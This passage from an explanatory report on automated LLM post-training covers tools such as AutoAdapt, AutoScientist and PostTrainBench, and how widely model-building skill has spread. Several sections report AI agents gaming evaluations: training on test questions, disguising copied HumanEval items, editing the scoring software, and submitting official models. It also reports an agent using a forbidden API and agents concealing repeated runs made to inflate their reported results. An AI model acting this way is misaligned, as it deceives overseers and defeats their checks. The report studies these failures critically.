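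By this stage the plan contains ranges instead of exact settings. For the medical questions, the agents suggested a learning rate between 0.00001 and 0.0005 and between 3 and 10 passes over the data. A component called AutoRefine narrows these down, and it is a direct descendant of Auto-sklearn's search. It begins with about three real training runs on a tenth of the data. A language model then guesses how the results would change if each setting moved up or down, and a statistical method called a Gaussian process uses the real results and the guesses to estimate the outcome at settings that nobody has tried. Each candidate gets a score:

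score = predicted result + c × uncertainty of the prediction

The number c sets how much weight the search gives to uncertainty. With c set to 1, a setting with a predicted accuracy of 58% and an uncertainty of 4 points scores 62, which beats the 61 scored by a setting with a predicted accuracy of 60% and an uncertainty of 1 point. The language model picks the next real run from the high-scoring settings. After five to ten runs, further trials brought little improvement. After the search, AutoAdapt trains the final model on all the data.

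Sinha and colleagues ran two tests of AutoAdapt. In the first, they fixed the base model and the length of training, so only the other settings could differ. In the second, AutoAdapt and three older AutoML agents could choose any model and method. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Default settings, fixed model | AutoAdapt, fixed model | AutoAdapt, free choice | Best rival, free choice |
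|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH) | 26.2 | 27.8 | 17.0 | 8.6 |
| Pre-engineering mathematics | 65.8 | 67.7 | 65.1 | 28.0 |
| Medical exam questions | 58.1 | 61.3 | 63.6 | 74.6 |
| Legal reasoning | 86.2 | 89.2 | 92.5 | 85.9 |
| School science | 78.2 | 83.8 | 90.9 | 76.7 |
| Python programming | 68.0 | 68.3 | 68.0 | 39.9 |
| Deciding when to use a tool | 46.9 | 54.5 | 58.5 | 52.3 |

With the model fixed, AutoAdapt beat the default settings of Hugging Face, the main library for this work, on all seven tasks, by an average of 3.3 points. The improvement ranged from almost nothing in programming to 7.6 points in deciding when to use a tool. The average gain was modest, but AutoAdapt added only about 15 minutes and $4 per task, according to Sinha and colleagues. Microsoft's own summary, *AutoAdapt*, gives about 30 minutes and $4.

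The paper reports that AutoAdapt achieved an average relative improvement of 25% over earlier AutoML systems, but much of that gain came from how often those systems failed. One of them typically needed eight rounds of manual repair before its code would run, and the others scored zero on several tasks even after repairs. AutoAdapt's plans ran the first time on every task. This is mostly evidence of reliability, which matters a great deal to a user who can't repair training code. When the other systems received AutoAdapt's map, database and code templates, the gaps shrank to a few points on most tasks, and one system outperformed AutoAdapt in mathematics.

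AutoAdapt had mixed results when it chose its own base model. Its science score rose by seven points, but its mathematics score fell to 17.0%, from 27.8% with the researchers' choice of model. One of the older agents beat it by 11 points on the medical questions. A stronger planner than GPT-4.1-mini, which was nearly a year old when the paper came out, might choose better.

The users in these experiments had also asked for 90% accuracy. AutoAdapt reached that on legal reasoning, science and sorting shopping products, but missed it on the other six tasks measured by accuracy. A tenth task, diagnosing faults in Microsoft's cloud, used a scale from 1 to 5, and AutoAdapt's model averaged 2.3. A 2 means an answer has only a few relevant points and misses significant details. This was still the best result of any system tested, so the best available recipe does not guarantee a usable model. Sinha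 and colleagues describe AutoAdapt as support for human decisions, not a replacement for careful evaluation.

### AutoScientist's evidence

AutoScientist, from the start-up Adaption, changes both the training data and the training recipe, whereas AutoAdapt leaves the data unchanged. The right recipe depends on the data. Ten passes over 1,000 varied examples may work well, but ten passes over 28,000 near-copies of them could make the model memorise the wording. Sara Hooker, Adaption's co-founder, said in a 2026 talk that letting an agent generate data had not been enough, and that the system also had to control the data's quality and choose training settings to suit each change (Hooker's *Adaption Labs — Gradient-Free Continual Learning*). AutoScientist also alters many settings at once, which researchers tend to avoid because it makes an experiment harder to interpret.

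Adaption presents this as a way around a shortage of experts. At the launch, it claimed that fewer than a thousand people can shape a frontier model, according to Chowdhry's trade-press summary, *Adaption*. About a month later, Hooker said that fewer than 5,000 can train frontier models at scale. The two claims describe the group slightly differently, and neither estimate is backed by a count. Both concern frontier models, whereas AutoScientist automates the adaptation of existing models.

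The company's main evidence is a comparison with its own researchers. Chowdhry reports that in internal tests across eight industries and a range of models and dataset sizes, AutoScientist's configurations did 35% better on average than those the researchers had chosen, and the win rate rose from 48% to 64%. That rise is a relative increase of 33%, so "35% better" appears to mean a relative gain in win rate, not 35% more correct answers.

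A win rate comes from head-to-head comparisons:

win rate = comparisons that the adapted model wins / all comparisons

On Adaption's platform, the win rate compares the trained model with the base model on questions held back from training. If ties are rare, a 50% win rate means that training made no overall difference. A win rate measures how often one answer beats another, but not by how much or whether either answer was good enough to use. It also depends on the judge. For example, lawyers preferred Harvey's first custom model largely because its answers were longer.

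If the staff comparison used the same measure, the researchers' 48% is surprisingly low, because it means their models lost to the untrained base model slightly more often than they won. AutoScientist's 64% would then be an improvement on the base model, but the human configurations would be a weak standard to beat. Hooker's explanation is that a researcher usually knows a few families of models well, while the software can search more widely. The comparison would be fair only if the researchers also had as many attempts as the software and the same freedom to rewrite the data.

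Hooker said that many win rates clustered just above 60% because the software was allowed to stop once it passed that mark, and that performance kept improving after Adaption removed the limit. So the early figures may understate what the system can do. But stopping at a target can also push them up by chance. If training had achieved nothing, a single test of 100 comparisons would still exceed 60% about 1.8% of the time, and at least one of ten independent tests would do so about 16% of the time. Adaption can avoid this problem by measuring the final win rate on fresh questions.

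A win rate can mean little without the number of comparisons, as one customer's result shows. The customer trained a model to interpret technical changes to cryptocurrency systems and published its details in a model card on FriendliAI, a hosting service. The customer supplied 1,002 rows of data covering about 272 distinct events, and the platform expanded the data to 27,965 rows, or roughly 100 per event. After five rounds, the best version beat the base model in 52.56% of comparisons, which the card calls "a modest but real, measurable improvement".

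The card doesn't give the number of comparisons, but the smallest test that could produce 52.56% has 78, with 41 wins, only two more than an even split. A model that training had not improved would do at least that well 37% of the time. If the platform used the same 78 comparisons to choose the best of five such versions, the chosen one would do at least that well about 90% of the time. The test may have been much larger, but it would have needed nearly 1,500 comparisons for a result of 52.56% to be clearly distinguishable from chance.

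The platform also gave this adaptation a quality grade of A, so a high grade evidently doesn't guarantee much improvement over the base model. Outside tests such as PostTrainBench, which measures how well AI agents post-train models, are a better guide to what automation can do than the grade or Adaption's comparison with its staff.

### Defining success, supplying data and judging results

All these tools need someone to define success. Qiao described a coding model that Fireworks AI had rewarded for minimising compilation errors. It learned to write no code, which earned a perfect score. A person would spot this shortcut at once, but subtler reward hacking is easier to miss. Automating the search makes a badly chosen measure more dangerous, because a system that tries hundreds of recipes has more chances to find such a shortcut. The insurer would have to decide for itself how much worse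 it is for its claims model to refuse a valid claim than to pay an invalid one.

The customer also has to supply the data, or at least judge it. Qiao says the team that runs the product is usually the best judge of the data's quality, and that these teams now have to be closely involved in training. Fireworks AI sells training services, so it has little reason to exaggerate how much work is left for its customers. Synthetic data reduces the number of examples people have to write, but they still have to judge the data. A platform can turn 272 events into 28,000 rows, but it can't identify which kinds of event the user forgot to include.

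Finally, somebody has to check the finished model on material the platform has never seen. Qiao recommends a trial with real users, partly because a model can lose quality when it moves from the training software to the software that serves customers. The insurer could start by setting aside 500 old claims, having experienced handlers agree on the right outcomes, and running both the new model and the unmodified base model on them. But a score of 90% on 500 claims has a margin of error of about 2.6 points, so an improvement as small as AutoAdapt's average of 3.3 points would be hard to distinguish from chance.

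## Can AI agents replace a post-training team?

Unlike AutoAdapt and AutoScientist, which follow procedures that people designed for adapting models, general coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have no such procedure. Each is a language model connected to software that lets it search the web, write and run programs, and read the errors, which covers much of what a post-training engineer does at a keyboard. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested how well these agents can post-train a model without human help.

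### How PostTrainBench works

Each agent receives a small base model, a target test, one Nvidia H100 chip and ten hours. It can use the internet, but it gets no starter code, training data or suggested settings. The four base models are Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B, all with 4 billion parameters or fewer and no post-training. The seven tests range from school mathematics to health advice. An agent submits a separately trained model for each of the 28 pairings of base model and test.

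Under the instructions, an agent may not train on the test's questions or answers, change the scoring program, or submit anything except a trained version of the model it received. It may run the scoring program as often as it likes. Another agent, running OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex, then judges each run by reading its code. The judge is told that the code is a student's work and asked whether the student trained on test data or used a forbidden model. A flagged run gets the untrained base model's score.

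The overall score is a weighted average of the seven tests. Rank and colleagues calculate each weight as follows, then scale the weights so that they add up to 1:

weight of a test = 1 / (official models' average score − base models' average score)

The official models are the versions that the base models' developers post-trained and released. They score 85.0% on function calling, while the base models score 1.5%. Because this gap is so wide, the test has a weight of only 0.07. The gap in competition mathematics, from 1.7% to 29.2%, is a third as wide, so that test has a weight of 0.23. With these weights, closing the whole gap on any one test adds the same 6.2 points to an agent's overall score. An agent that makes no improvement to the base models scores 7.5%, and one that matched the official models on every test would score 51.1%.

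### One agent's ten hours

Rank and colleagues published a condensed record of Claude Opus 4.5 training Gemma-3-4B for HumanEval, a test in which a model completes short Python functions. The agent wrote a to-do list, checked the clock and tested the base model on 20 questions, all of which the model failed. It then searched the web for a public dataset of programming exercises and wrote a program for supervised fine-tuning with LoRA. The program dropped any exercise that contained any of more than 70 HumanEval function names, a sensible precaution against training on the answers.

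The agent then badly misjudged how long training would take. It planned two passes over 203,178 examples, but a time limit stopped the run after 5 hours and 43 minutes, with 38% complete. At that speed the full run would have taken about 15 hours, which the agent could have worked out in the first few minutes.

With just under four hours left, the agent cut training to one pass over 20,000 examples. This time training finished, but the model would not load. The agent worked out that Gemma 3 also handles images and that the model was missing a configuration file for them. It downloaded the file and measured 28.7% on 150 questions. With 48 minutes left, it started a last run of two passes over 30,000 examples, which reached 37.3%.

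The whole attempt cost $4.62 in model fees and at most about $30 for the chip. Prompting alone doesn't explain the improvement, because Gemma-3-4B scores only 0.5% on HumanEval with worked examples in its prompt. But the official models average 71.5% on this test, and the agent spent more than half its time on a run it never used.

### The March 2026 results

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall score in March. The table shows averages across the four base models, in per cent. The second column of scores comes from giving the untrained models a few worked examples in their prompts.

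| Test | Base models | Base models with examples | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Official models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Function calling (BFCL) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
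| Creative writing (ArenaHard) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| Health advice (HealthBench) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

Opus 4.6 closed 36% of the gap between the base models and the official ones. Worked examples closed 24% of it without any training. Base models often produce the right answer in a form that the scoring program can't read, and either a few examples or a little training can fix that.

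Random guessing on GPQA, a science test, would score 25%, and the base models score 8.5% only because so many of their answers are unreadable. Opus 4.6 raised them to about the level of guessing, which accounts for almost a quarter of its overall gain. Function calling accounts for another third. The other six tests contribute 17.5 points to Opus 4.6's score and 18.0 points to the score of the base models with examples. So in March the best agent had done well at function calling, but otherwise achieved about as much as putting examples in the prompt.

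For this reason, Rank and colleagues expected progress from 7.5% to around 30% to be fairly easy. They thought approaching 50% would probably take distillation from stronger models, reinforcement learning or new methods. The agents rarely tried any of these. All of them relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning and put most of their effort into data and settings. Only agents running Claude models used reinforcement learning, Sonnet 4.6 in a third of its jobs and Opus 4.6 in 3%.

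Rank and colleagues point out that examples of supervised fine-tuning are common on the internet, and so in the agents' training data. More advanced methods may be harder for an agent to learn this way because, according to Lambert, the open literature on post-training has long lacked many key ideas.

Many agents also stopped early. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically finished within two or three hours, and the team abandoned a trial with a 20-hour limit because agents often stopped before the tenth hour. The harness made a large difference for some models. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's harness but 7.7% in the open-source OpenCode, barely better than no training.

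### Why narrow targets are easier

GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's official version of the same model. Function calling means turning a request into a command for another program, such as one that looks up a booking by its number. The commands are short and strictly formatted, and software can check them exactly, so an agent can quickly test whether a change has helped.

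Google was also solving a harder problem. Its model has to hold conversations, reason, write code and work in many languages, and any change that helps with one of these can damage another. The agent only had to improve function calling. A second agent-trained model, based on SmolLM3-3B, beat the official version 91% to 84% on the same test, even though the developer, Hugging Face, had specifically trained that version to use tools.

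The 89% result deserves some caution. Hugging Face, which also hosts datasets, stores the function-calling test under the label "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often mistook it for training data and trained on it. Over 12 attempts at this test, Rank and colleagues found reward hacking on three of the four base models. Flagged runs get the base score, so the judge presumably cleared the 89% run, but it could have missed reward hacking.

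Agents also beat an official model on the science test, by 33% to 31%. The difference is about nine of the test's 448 questions and could easily be due to chance, though Rank and colleagues call it a substantial gain.

A narrow target suits many companies. An insurer that needs a model to extract the date and cost of each loss can do without one that writes poetry, but the model must still follow instructions. Thinking Machines' model stopped doing so after it was trained on company documents. PostTrainBench doesn't measure which abilities a model loses in training.

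### Versions 1.1 and 1.2

Scores rose quickly after March. The best agent scored 27.9% in the version of *PostTrainBench* for ICML, a machine-learning conference. In July the benchmark team released version 1.1, which it described as hardened against reward hacking. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists official results from that version, including 28.6% for Claude Opus 4.7, 32.0% for the open-weight Kimi K3 and 33.8% for Claude Opus 4.8. Version 1.2 followed in September and came with written rules for a judge that checks how agents use outside AI services. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 43.8% on this version.

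If the reference scores are unchanged, Opus 5.5 closed 83% of the gap, compared with 36% for Opus 4.6. Much of this must be real progress, because 43.8% is far above what better formatting could achieve. But scores from different versions are not strictly comparable, since the rules and judging changed along with the agents.

Opus 4.6's programming score shows how much judging can matter. It received 12 flags in 84 runs, eight of them on HumanEval, which it attempted only 12 times. Flagged runs get the untrained model's score, so if each flag was for a different run, this happened to two-thirds of its HumanEval runs. That may be why it averaged 24.7% on HumanEval while the weaker Sonnet 4.6 averaged 42.4%. A more lenient judge would have given the same work a higher score, and an agent that learned to avoid flags could improve its score without getting better at training models.

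Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, takes its PostTrainBench figures from the official public leaderboard and records which harness each agent used. It says the final score reflects broad post-training competence. That is true in that one agent has to handle seven different tests, but each model it submits has to pass only one.

The human reference score is still 51.1%. It comes from the official models, whose developers had thousands of chip-hours and wanted models that were good at many things. An expert with ten hours, one chip and a single test to aim at might well score higher. An agent that passes 51.1% will have beaten general-purpose models at their weak points, which is a lower standard than replacing the teams that made them.

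### Reward hacking by training agents

In an audit of more agents, Rank and colleagues' judge raised 23 flags for misuse of test data across five agents. Some of the cheating was blatant. MiniMax M2.5 repeated all 448 science questions ten times in its training data and wrote in a code comment that this was to overfit to the test. After several failed attempts at training, Kimi K2.5 submitted Qwen's official model instead and said so in its notes.

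Other cases were harder to spot. Opus 4.6 put HumanEval problems into its training data, and in one run it changed only the function names, by adding "_custom". It also identified, by number, the function-calling questions its model had got wrong and generated training examples to match them. The rules allow agents to look at test questions, so learning from a model's mistakes is hard to distinguish from copying the test.

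During a long job, an agent may also stop following a rule it was given at the start. About two and a half hours into one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that the rules barred it from generating training data with OpenAI's API, the paid service through which programs use OpenAI's models. Around the seventh hour, after several attempts had produced garbled text, it used the API to generate the data anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the text the agent could see. A company therefore can't rely on stating a rule only once, at the start of a long job.

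Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most flags. Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding shortcuts, but their results only partly support this, because Gemini 3.1 Pro came second, with 21.6%, and had no flags.

The benchmark team has added defences as problems appeared. In early trials a Codex agent edited the scoring software and Claude downloaded an official model, so the team rewrote the instructions and introduced the judge. Versions 1.1 and 1.2 tightened the checks again. Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the judge is still fallible. Its original prompt told it to treat unclear cases as violations, but also to clear a run if the arguments that no cheating had occurred outweighed the arguments that it had.

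*BAITBENCH* (2026) measures the problem more directly by planting optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. The designers know where each shortcut is, so they don't have to work out an agent's intentions from thousands of lines of code.

### Stronger teachers and visible tests

Agents can also raise their scores by distillation from a stronger "teacher" model, which PostTrainBench allows if the teacher runs on the agent's own machine. Gao and colleagues object that distillation may let an agent gain points with a fairly simple strategy. In their comparison, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never used a larger teacher, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did so in ten runs and had the highest score, 36.4%. Six of those ten runs were on creative writing or health advice, where the scoring is complicated and a good teacher's answers are an easy way to learn which answers score well.

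Whether this counts against the benchmark depends on the question it is being used to answer. Distillation is a standard technique, which Rank and colleagues named in March as a likely way to raise scores, and a company would be happy to use it wherever the teacher model's licence allowed. But part of a high score can then be due to the work of whoever trained the teacher.

The lack of a hidden test is a more serious weakness. *BAITBENCH* notes that the scoring program given to agents runs on the benchmark's own test set. An agent can therefore train several versions of a model, score them all on that test set and submit the best one without breaking any rule. Choosing a version this way favours models that happen to do well on those particular questions. Gao and colleagues found that the best runs often start with a small part of the test and return to the full test later, because gains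 on the part may not carry over to the whole.

Rank and colleagues concede that agents optimise for single tests, that ten hours on one chip is unlike real post-training, and that success on a narrow target does not mean an agent could produce a versatile assistant. They plan to replace tests as agents master them and to release harder versions. A second, private set of questions for each test would deal with the selection problem more directly.

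### Copying the skill into a small model

Gao and colleagues, most of them at ByteDance and Chinese universities, asked whether a small open-weight model could learn to do post-training by imitating stronger agents. In November 2026 they reported that training had raised a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on PostTrainBench from 13.08% to 29.95%. GPT-5.5 scored 27.8% in the same setup.

They first needed practice tasks. Software searched three years of papers from leading conferences, along with a platform of ready-made evaluations, and found 547 candidates. Agents located each dataset and got its scoring code to run, which left 315. The team then removed tasks that gave unstable scores or failed to separate a strong model from a weak one. The remaining 281 tasks, called RSI-Dojo, cover ten fields, including science, medicine, safety and finance.

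Frontier models then attempted these tasks, with up to five hours for each, and even they made basic mistakes. In a sample of 100 attempts, 23 produced a model that didn't stop writing when it should, because the agent had mishandled the marker that ends a text, and 22 used too little training data. Gao and colleagues added instructions that warned about such errors, and the number of attempts that used too little data fell to 3. They discarded attempts in which the agent showed bad habits, cheated or failed to improve the model, and kept 324 sessions. They then used supervised fine-tuning on the records of these sessions to produce the final model, RSI-Dojo-35B-A3B.

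The filtering mattered a great deal. On a shorter version of the benchmark, where 100 means matching the official models, Gao and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the sessions:

| Sessions kept for training | Score on the shorter benchmark |
|---|---|
| Those without bad habits | 30.7 |
| Those that improved the model | 26.1 |
| Those that met both conditions | 53.3 |

The untrained Qwen model scored 5.8. Neither condition was enough alone, which makes sense because a session with poor decisions can succeed by luck and a careful one can fail.

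Training mainly made the model more reliable. Before training, it completed at least one training run in 15 of the 28 jobs and improved the base model in 11. Afterwards, it completed a run in all 28 and improved the base model in 26. It also used its training runs more efficiently than GPT-5.5, with about 35% improving on its best result so far, compared with 21% for GPT-5.5.

Collecting the data probably took little compute. With the added instructions, 56% of a sample of attempts passed the filters. If that rate held throughout and each attempt used one chip, collecting 324 good sessions would have taken fewer than 3,000 chip-hours, about a thirtieth of what Thomson Reuters used for its final run. This estimate excludes the researchers' time and the fees for the frontier models.

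There are reasons to doubt that the model is as good a researcher as GPT-5.5. The practice jobs have the same form as PostTrainBench's, and some came from Inspect AI, a platform which is also used for some of the benchmark's tests. Gao and colleagues don't describe removing overlaps. They also downloaded in advance the datasets that other agents had used in published runs. All the models they ran had access to these datasets, and GPT-5.5 scored about the same as on the official leaderboard, but the datasets would be most useful to a weak model that couldn't search the web.

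The model also learned only what its examples contained. It scored zero in competition mathematics on the shorter benchmark, because the frontier agents had rarely succeeded at such tasks and the filters had removed their attempts. Nor did it learn distillation from a stronger teacher, since none of the sessions it trained on had used it. The experiment is good evidence that a small model can copy the routine parts of post-training, but not that it can train an improved version of itself, which Gao and colleagues leave for future work.

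### Research without a known recipe

PostTrainBench mostly rewards good use of known methods. Frontier labs also pay researchers to invent new ones, and the evidence on whether agents can do that is more mixed.

In Epoch AI's InnovationEval, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 chip-hours, without internet access, to develop a new post-training technique. The target to match was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading. However, Sol's method slowed training, and in equal time it achieved only 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique made no improvement.

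Both agents presented their results as successes. They had repeated almost identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a good score, and their working notes show that they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 wrote that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its final report, and Sol left them out of its own. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of the agents' research carefully, which removes some of the benefit of using them.

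Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, appeared to have memorised the SDPO paper, and Fable 5 received its full text in a separate trial. None of the three matched the original result, so the models had difficulty implementing a complex idea as well as thinking of one. But InnovationEval has used only one human invention so far, and SDPO might be unusually hard to reproduce.

Agents do much better when someone else has chosen the problem and defined the score. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, isolated skill at designing experiments by having each model plan them while a fixed coding agent carried them out. Across eight research problems, Claude Opus 5.5 reached the best human expert's score with less computing:

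compute multiplier = computing the expert needed / computing the model needed for the same score

Its multiplier was 2.3, so it could match 40 chip-hours of an expert's experiments in about 17. The uncertainty range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but even the low end is slightly better than the expert. Each run cost about a thirtieth as much.

Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* follows agents in a contest to train a small language model faster by improving its optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters. Fable 5 closed 81.7% of the gap between the starting point and the human record, while GPT-5.5 closed 8.1%. Fable 5 had closed about 41% after the first day and kept improving for more than a week, so a ten-hour test may understate what the newest agents can do.

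Newer tests extend this work to the rest of model building. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) has six tasks, from pre-training to managing a cluster of chips, and blocks internet access so that agents can't download a solution. In the pre-training task, the agent has 12 hours on four of Nvidia's GB300 chips to design and train a language model from scratch. A separate judge checks whether the model's reported perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, is plausible given its score for generating text. This should make it harder for an agent to win by reporting a figure that doesn't reflect the model's ability.

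### A private goal that is hard to score

Unlike an agent on PostTrainBench, an insurer that wants good settlement recommendations has no scoring program and no published dataset of its disputed claims. Opus 4.5 found thousands of programming exercises with a web search, but Hall (2026) argues in *There is no posttraining data commons* that such material is generally scarce. Pre-training could draw on a huge public stock of documents written for other reasons, but there is no comparable public stock of the tasks that post-training needs.

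The March results suggest that agents do much better on tasks with a clear score. Opus 4.6 closed 89% of the gap in function calling, where software can check every answer, but only 9% in creative writing, where another model judges quality. Later agents did better at writing partly by distilling stronger models. An insurer whose advantage lies in its handlers' unwritten judgement has no such model to distil.

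An insurer can still hand over much of the work to an agent. An attempt on a small model costs around $35, so an agent can write and debug the code for ten training recipes and try them all for less than the cost of a day of an engineer's time. The expensive part is giving the agent a reliable measure of success, because handlers would have to explain their decisions on old claims well enough for someone to turn them into a scoring guide.

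The insurer should keep the claims for its final test on a machine the agent can't reach. It should also run the untrained model on the same test, with a few worked examples in the prompt. That comparison would have shown how little most agents had achieved in March.

Somebody also has to read the agent's training data and logs, including those from runs it left out of its report. They need to understand post-training well enough to recognise a test question copied into the training data, or a repeat run that scored well by chance. The insurer may need one such person instead of a team, but without one it would have to trust the agent's report of its own results.

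## How far has model-building skill spread?

The best evidence of how far model-building skill has spread would be a count of the organisations that have improved a base model on a test it had not trained on, and repeated this when a better base model came out. A team that can repeat the work has learned how to do it, whereas a single success can come from luck or a good vendor. Nobody publishes such a count. Researchers instead count uploaded models, survey developers and measure how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, which are all indirect signs of skill.

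### Uploads and downloads

Most developers of open-weight models publish them on Hugging Face. In March, Hugging Face (2026) reported 13 million users and more than 2 million public models. By August it hosted 2.96 million, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a digest of the company's mid-year report. But 85.6% of them had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, which leaves about 426,000 with 200 or more. About 44,000 models, or 1.5%, accounted for 99.2% of all downloads.

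Downloads are a poor measure of use. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) explains that Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files as a download. An automated software test that fetches a small model a thousand times adds a thousand downloads, while a company that copies a model to its own machines once and then serves millions of customers adds one. A small model used to compare the meanings of texts, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months.

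Counts of derived models, which users make from somebody else's base model, come closer to measuring how far the skill has spread. But there are at least four different published counts for Qwen, the Alibaba family that users adapt most. In March, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 derived models, or more than 200,000 including every model tagged "Qwen". In August, it counted 151,448, while Alibaba claimed more than 300,000, according to Fortune (2026).

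Many of these uploads involve no training. By August, there were 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers, and Qwen's own developers had published only 54 of them. An engineer who converts one model to eight file sizes can add eight uploads without changing what the model has learned. The August report's figure of 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day, quoted by Constellation Research, therefore doesn't measure the number of new builders.

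Lambert and Brand filter out some of this. They follow about 1,500 leading language models, ignore derivatives with five downloads or fewer, and exclude GGUF conversions. Their data still show a spike in June 2024, which they attribute mostly to spam. By their count, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Llama's, from Meta, fell from a peak of 44% to 11%. These shares are good evidence of which base models people choose, but not of where those people work or how good their models are. The cryptocurrency model that won 52.56% of comparisons with its base would count the same as a very good model.

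Upload counts also exclude companies that keep their models private, probably including some of the most capable. Many uploaders are not companies. Longpre and colleagues compiled the weekly download history of 851,000 models for *Economies of Open Intelligence*. Hugging Face reports from their data that independent developers' models rose from 17% of downloads before 2022 to 39% in 2025, while industry's fell from about 70% to 37%. Much of the work of these individuals and small groups is compressing, adapting and redistributing other developers' models. So participation has broadened a great deal, but most of it requires far less skill than training a model like Thomson.

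### Surveys and hiring

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) draws on a survey that the research firm SlashData ran in May. Carey (2026), in *Mozilla Report*, gives the sample size as 1,494 developers. Among respondents, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. The 79% measures access to open models, since it includes developers who only send requests to one through an online service. Open models also reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which Mozilla blames on poor deployment tools.

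When the survey asked about difficulties with open models, 18% of developers named fine-tuning or customisation and 22% named a lack of specialised support. Many of the other 82% will never have tried to fine-tune a model, so we can't assume they are able to. Mozilla campaigns for open-source software, but it published these unflattering figures prominently.

People who deal with large companies describe much less activity. Scott Likens, chief AI engineer at the accounting firm PwC, told Kulp in August that clients were asking about open-weight models, but added, "I don't see it at scale at this point". Ara Kharazian, an economist at Ramp, which can see what its business customers spend, said spending on these models was growing at a "marginal but meaningful" rate. Forrester called companies' release of post-trained models "still a relative trickle".

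Some firms have also stopped building general models. According to Forrester, the data company Databricks ended work on its DBRX model because it cost too much, and the software company ServiceNow stopped updating its own model and now supports other developers' models. Both firms could build models but found it too expensive, so a count of companies that have ever trained a model would overstate how many still do.

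Hiring data could help, but job titles are ambiguous, since an "AI engineer" may write prompts or run reinforcement learning. Pay gives a rough idea of how scarce the most skilled researchers are. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living. This suggests that good researchers remain scarce, though it could also reflect how much money the American labs have. These salaries don't show how many people can fine-tune a model on specialised data such as insurance claims.

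### The lag behind closed models

The most quoted figure in this debate is how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months, or 8 points on its index of model capability, up from about three months the previous October. For example, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 came out in April and scored 151.6, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, so small differences between estimates of the lag mean little.

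Mozilla reached 4.4 months by a different route, using data from the evaluator METR on how long a task a model can complete half the time. It estimates that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so the lag implies:

closed models' task length / open models' task length = 2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

When the best closed model can handle 12-hour tasks, the best open one can handle tasks of about seven hours. Mozilla also finds that open models are improving faster, with the length of tasks they can handle doubling every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but this projection may not hold, because Epoch AI reports in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that the gap had widened slightly by May.

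A short lag can also coexist with a large gap in ability. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculates it as:

lag = release date of the open model − first date on which any closed model scored at least as high

By this measure, the lag in June was 3.4 months for GLM-5.2, which had matched GPT-5.4's score of 51. But Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60. The lag also varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, and the UK's AI institute found four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

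These figures describe the best open model at a given time, and only a handful of developers, such as Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, have produced one recently. If all but one of them stopped work, the lag might hardly change. The lag is strong evidence that access has spread, since anyone can download these models. It may also show that even these few developers can build frontier models, but that depends on how they caught up.

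### Papers, staff and vendors

Methods spread through papers. DeepSeek developed group relative policy optimisation, and Thomson Reuters and Harvey both later used a variant of it. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release. Several labs also produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Once a lab knows that something is possible, it can commit to it without worrying that the whole effort will fail.

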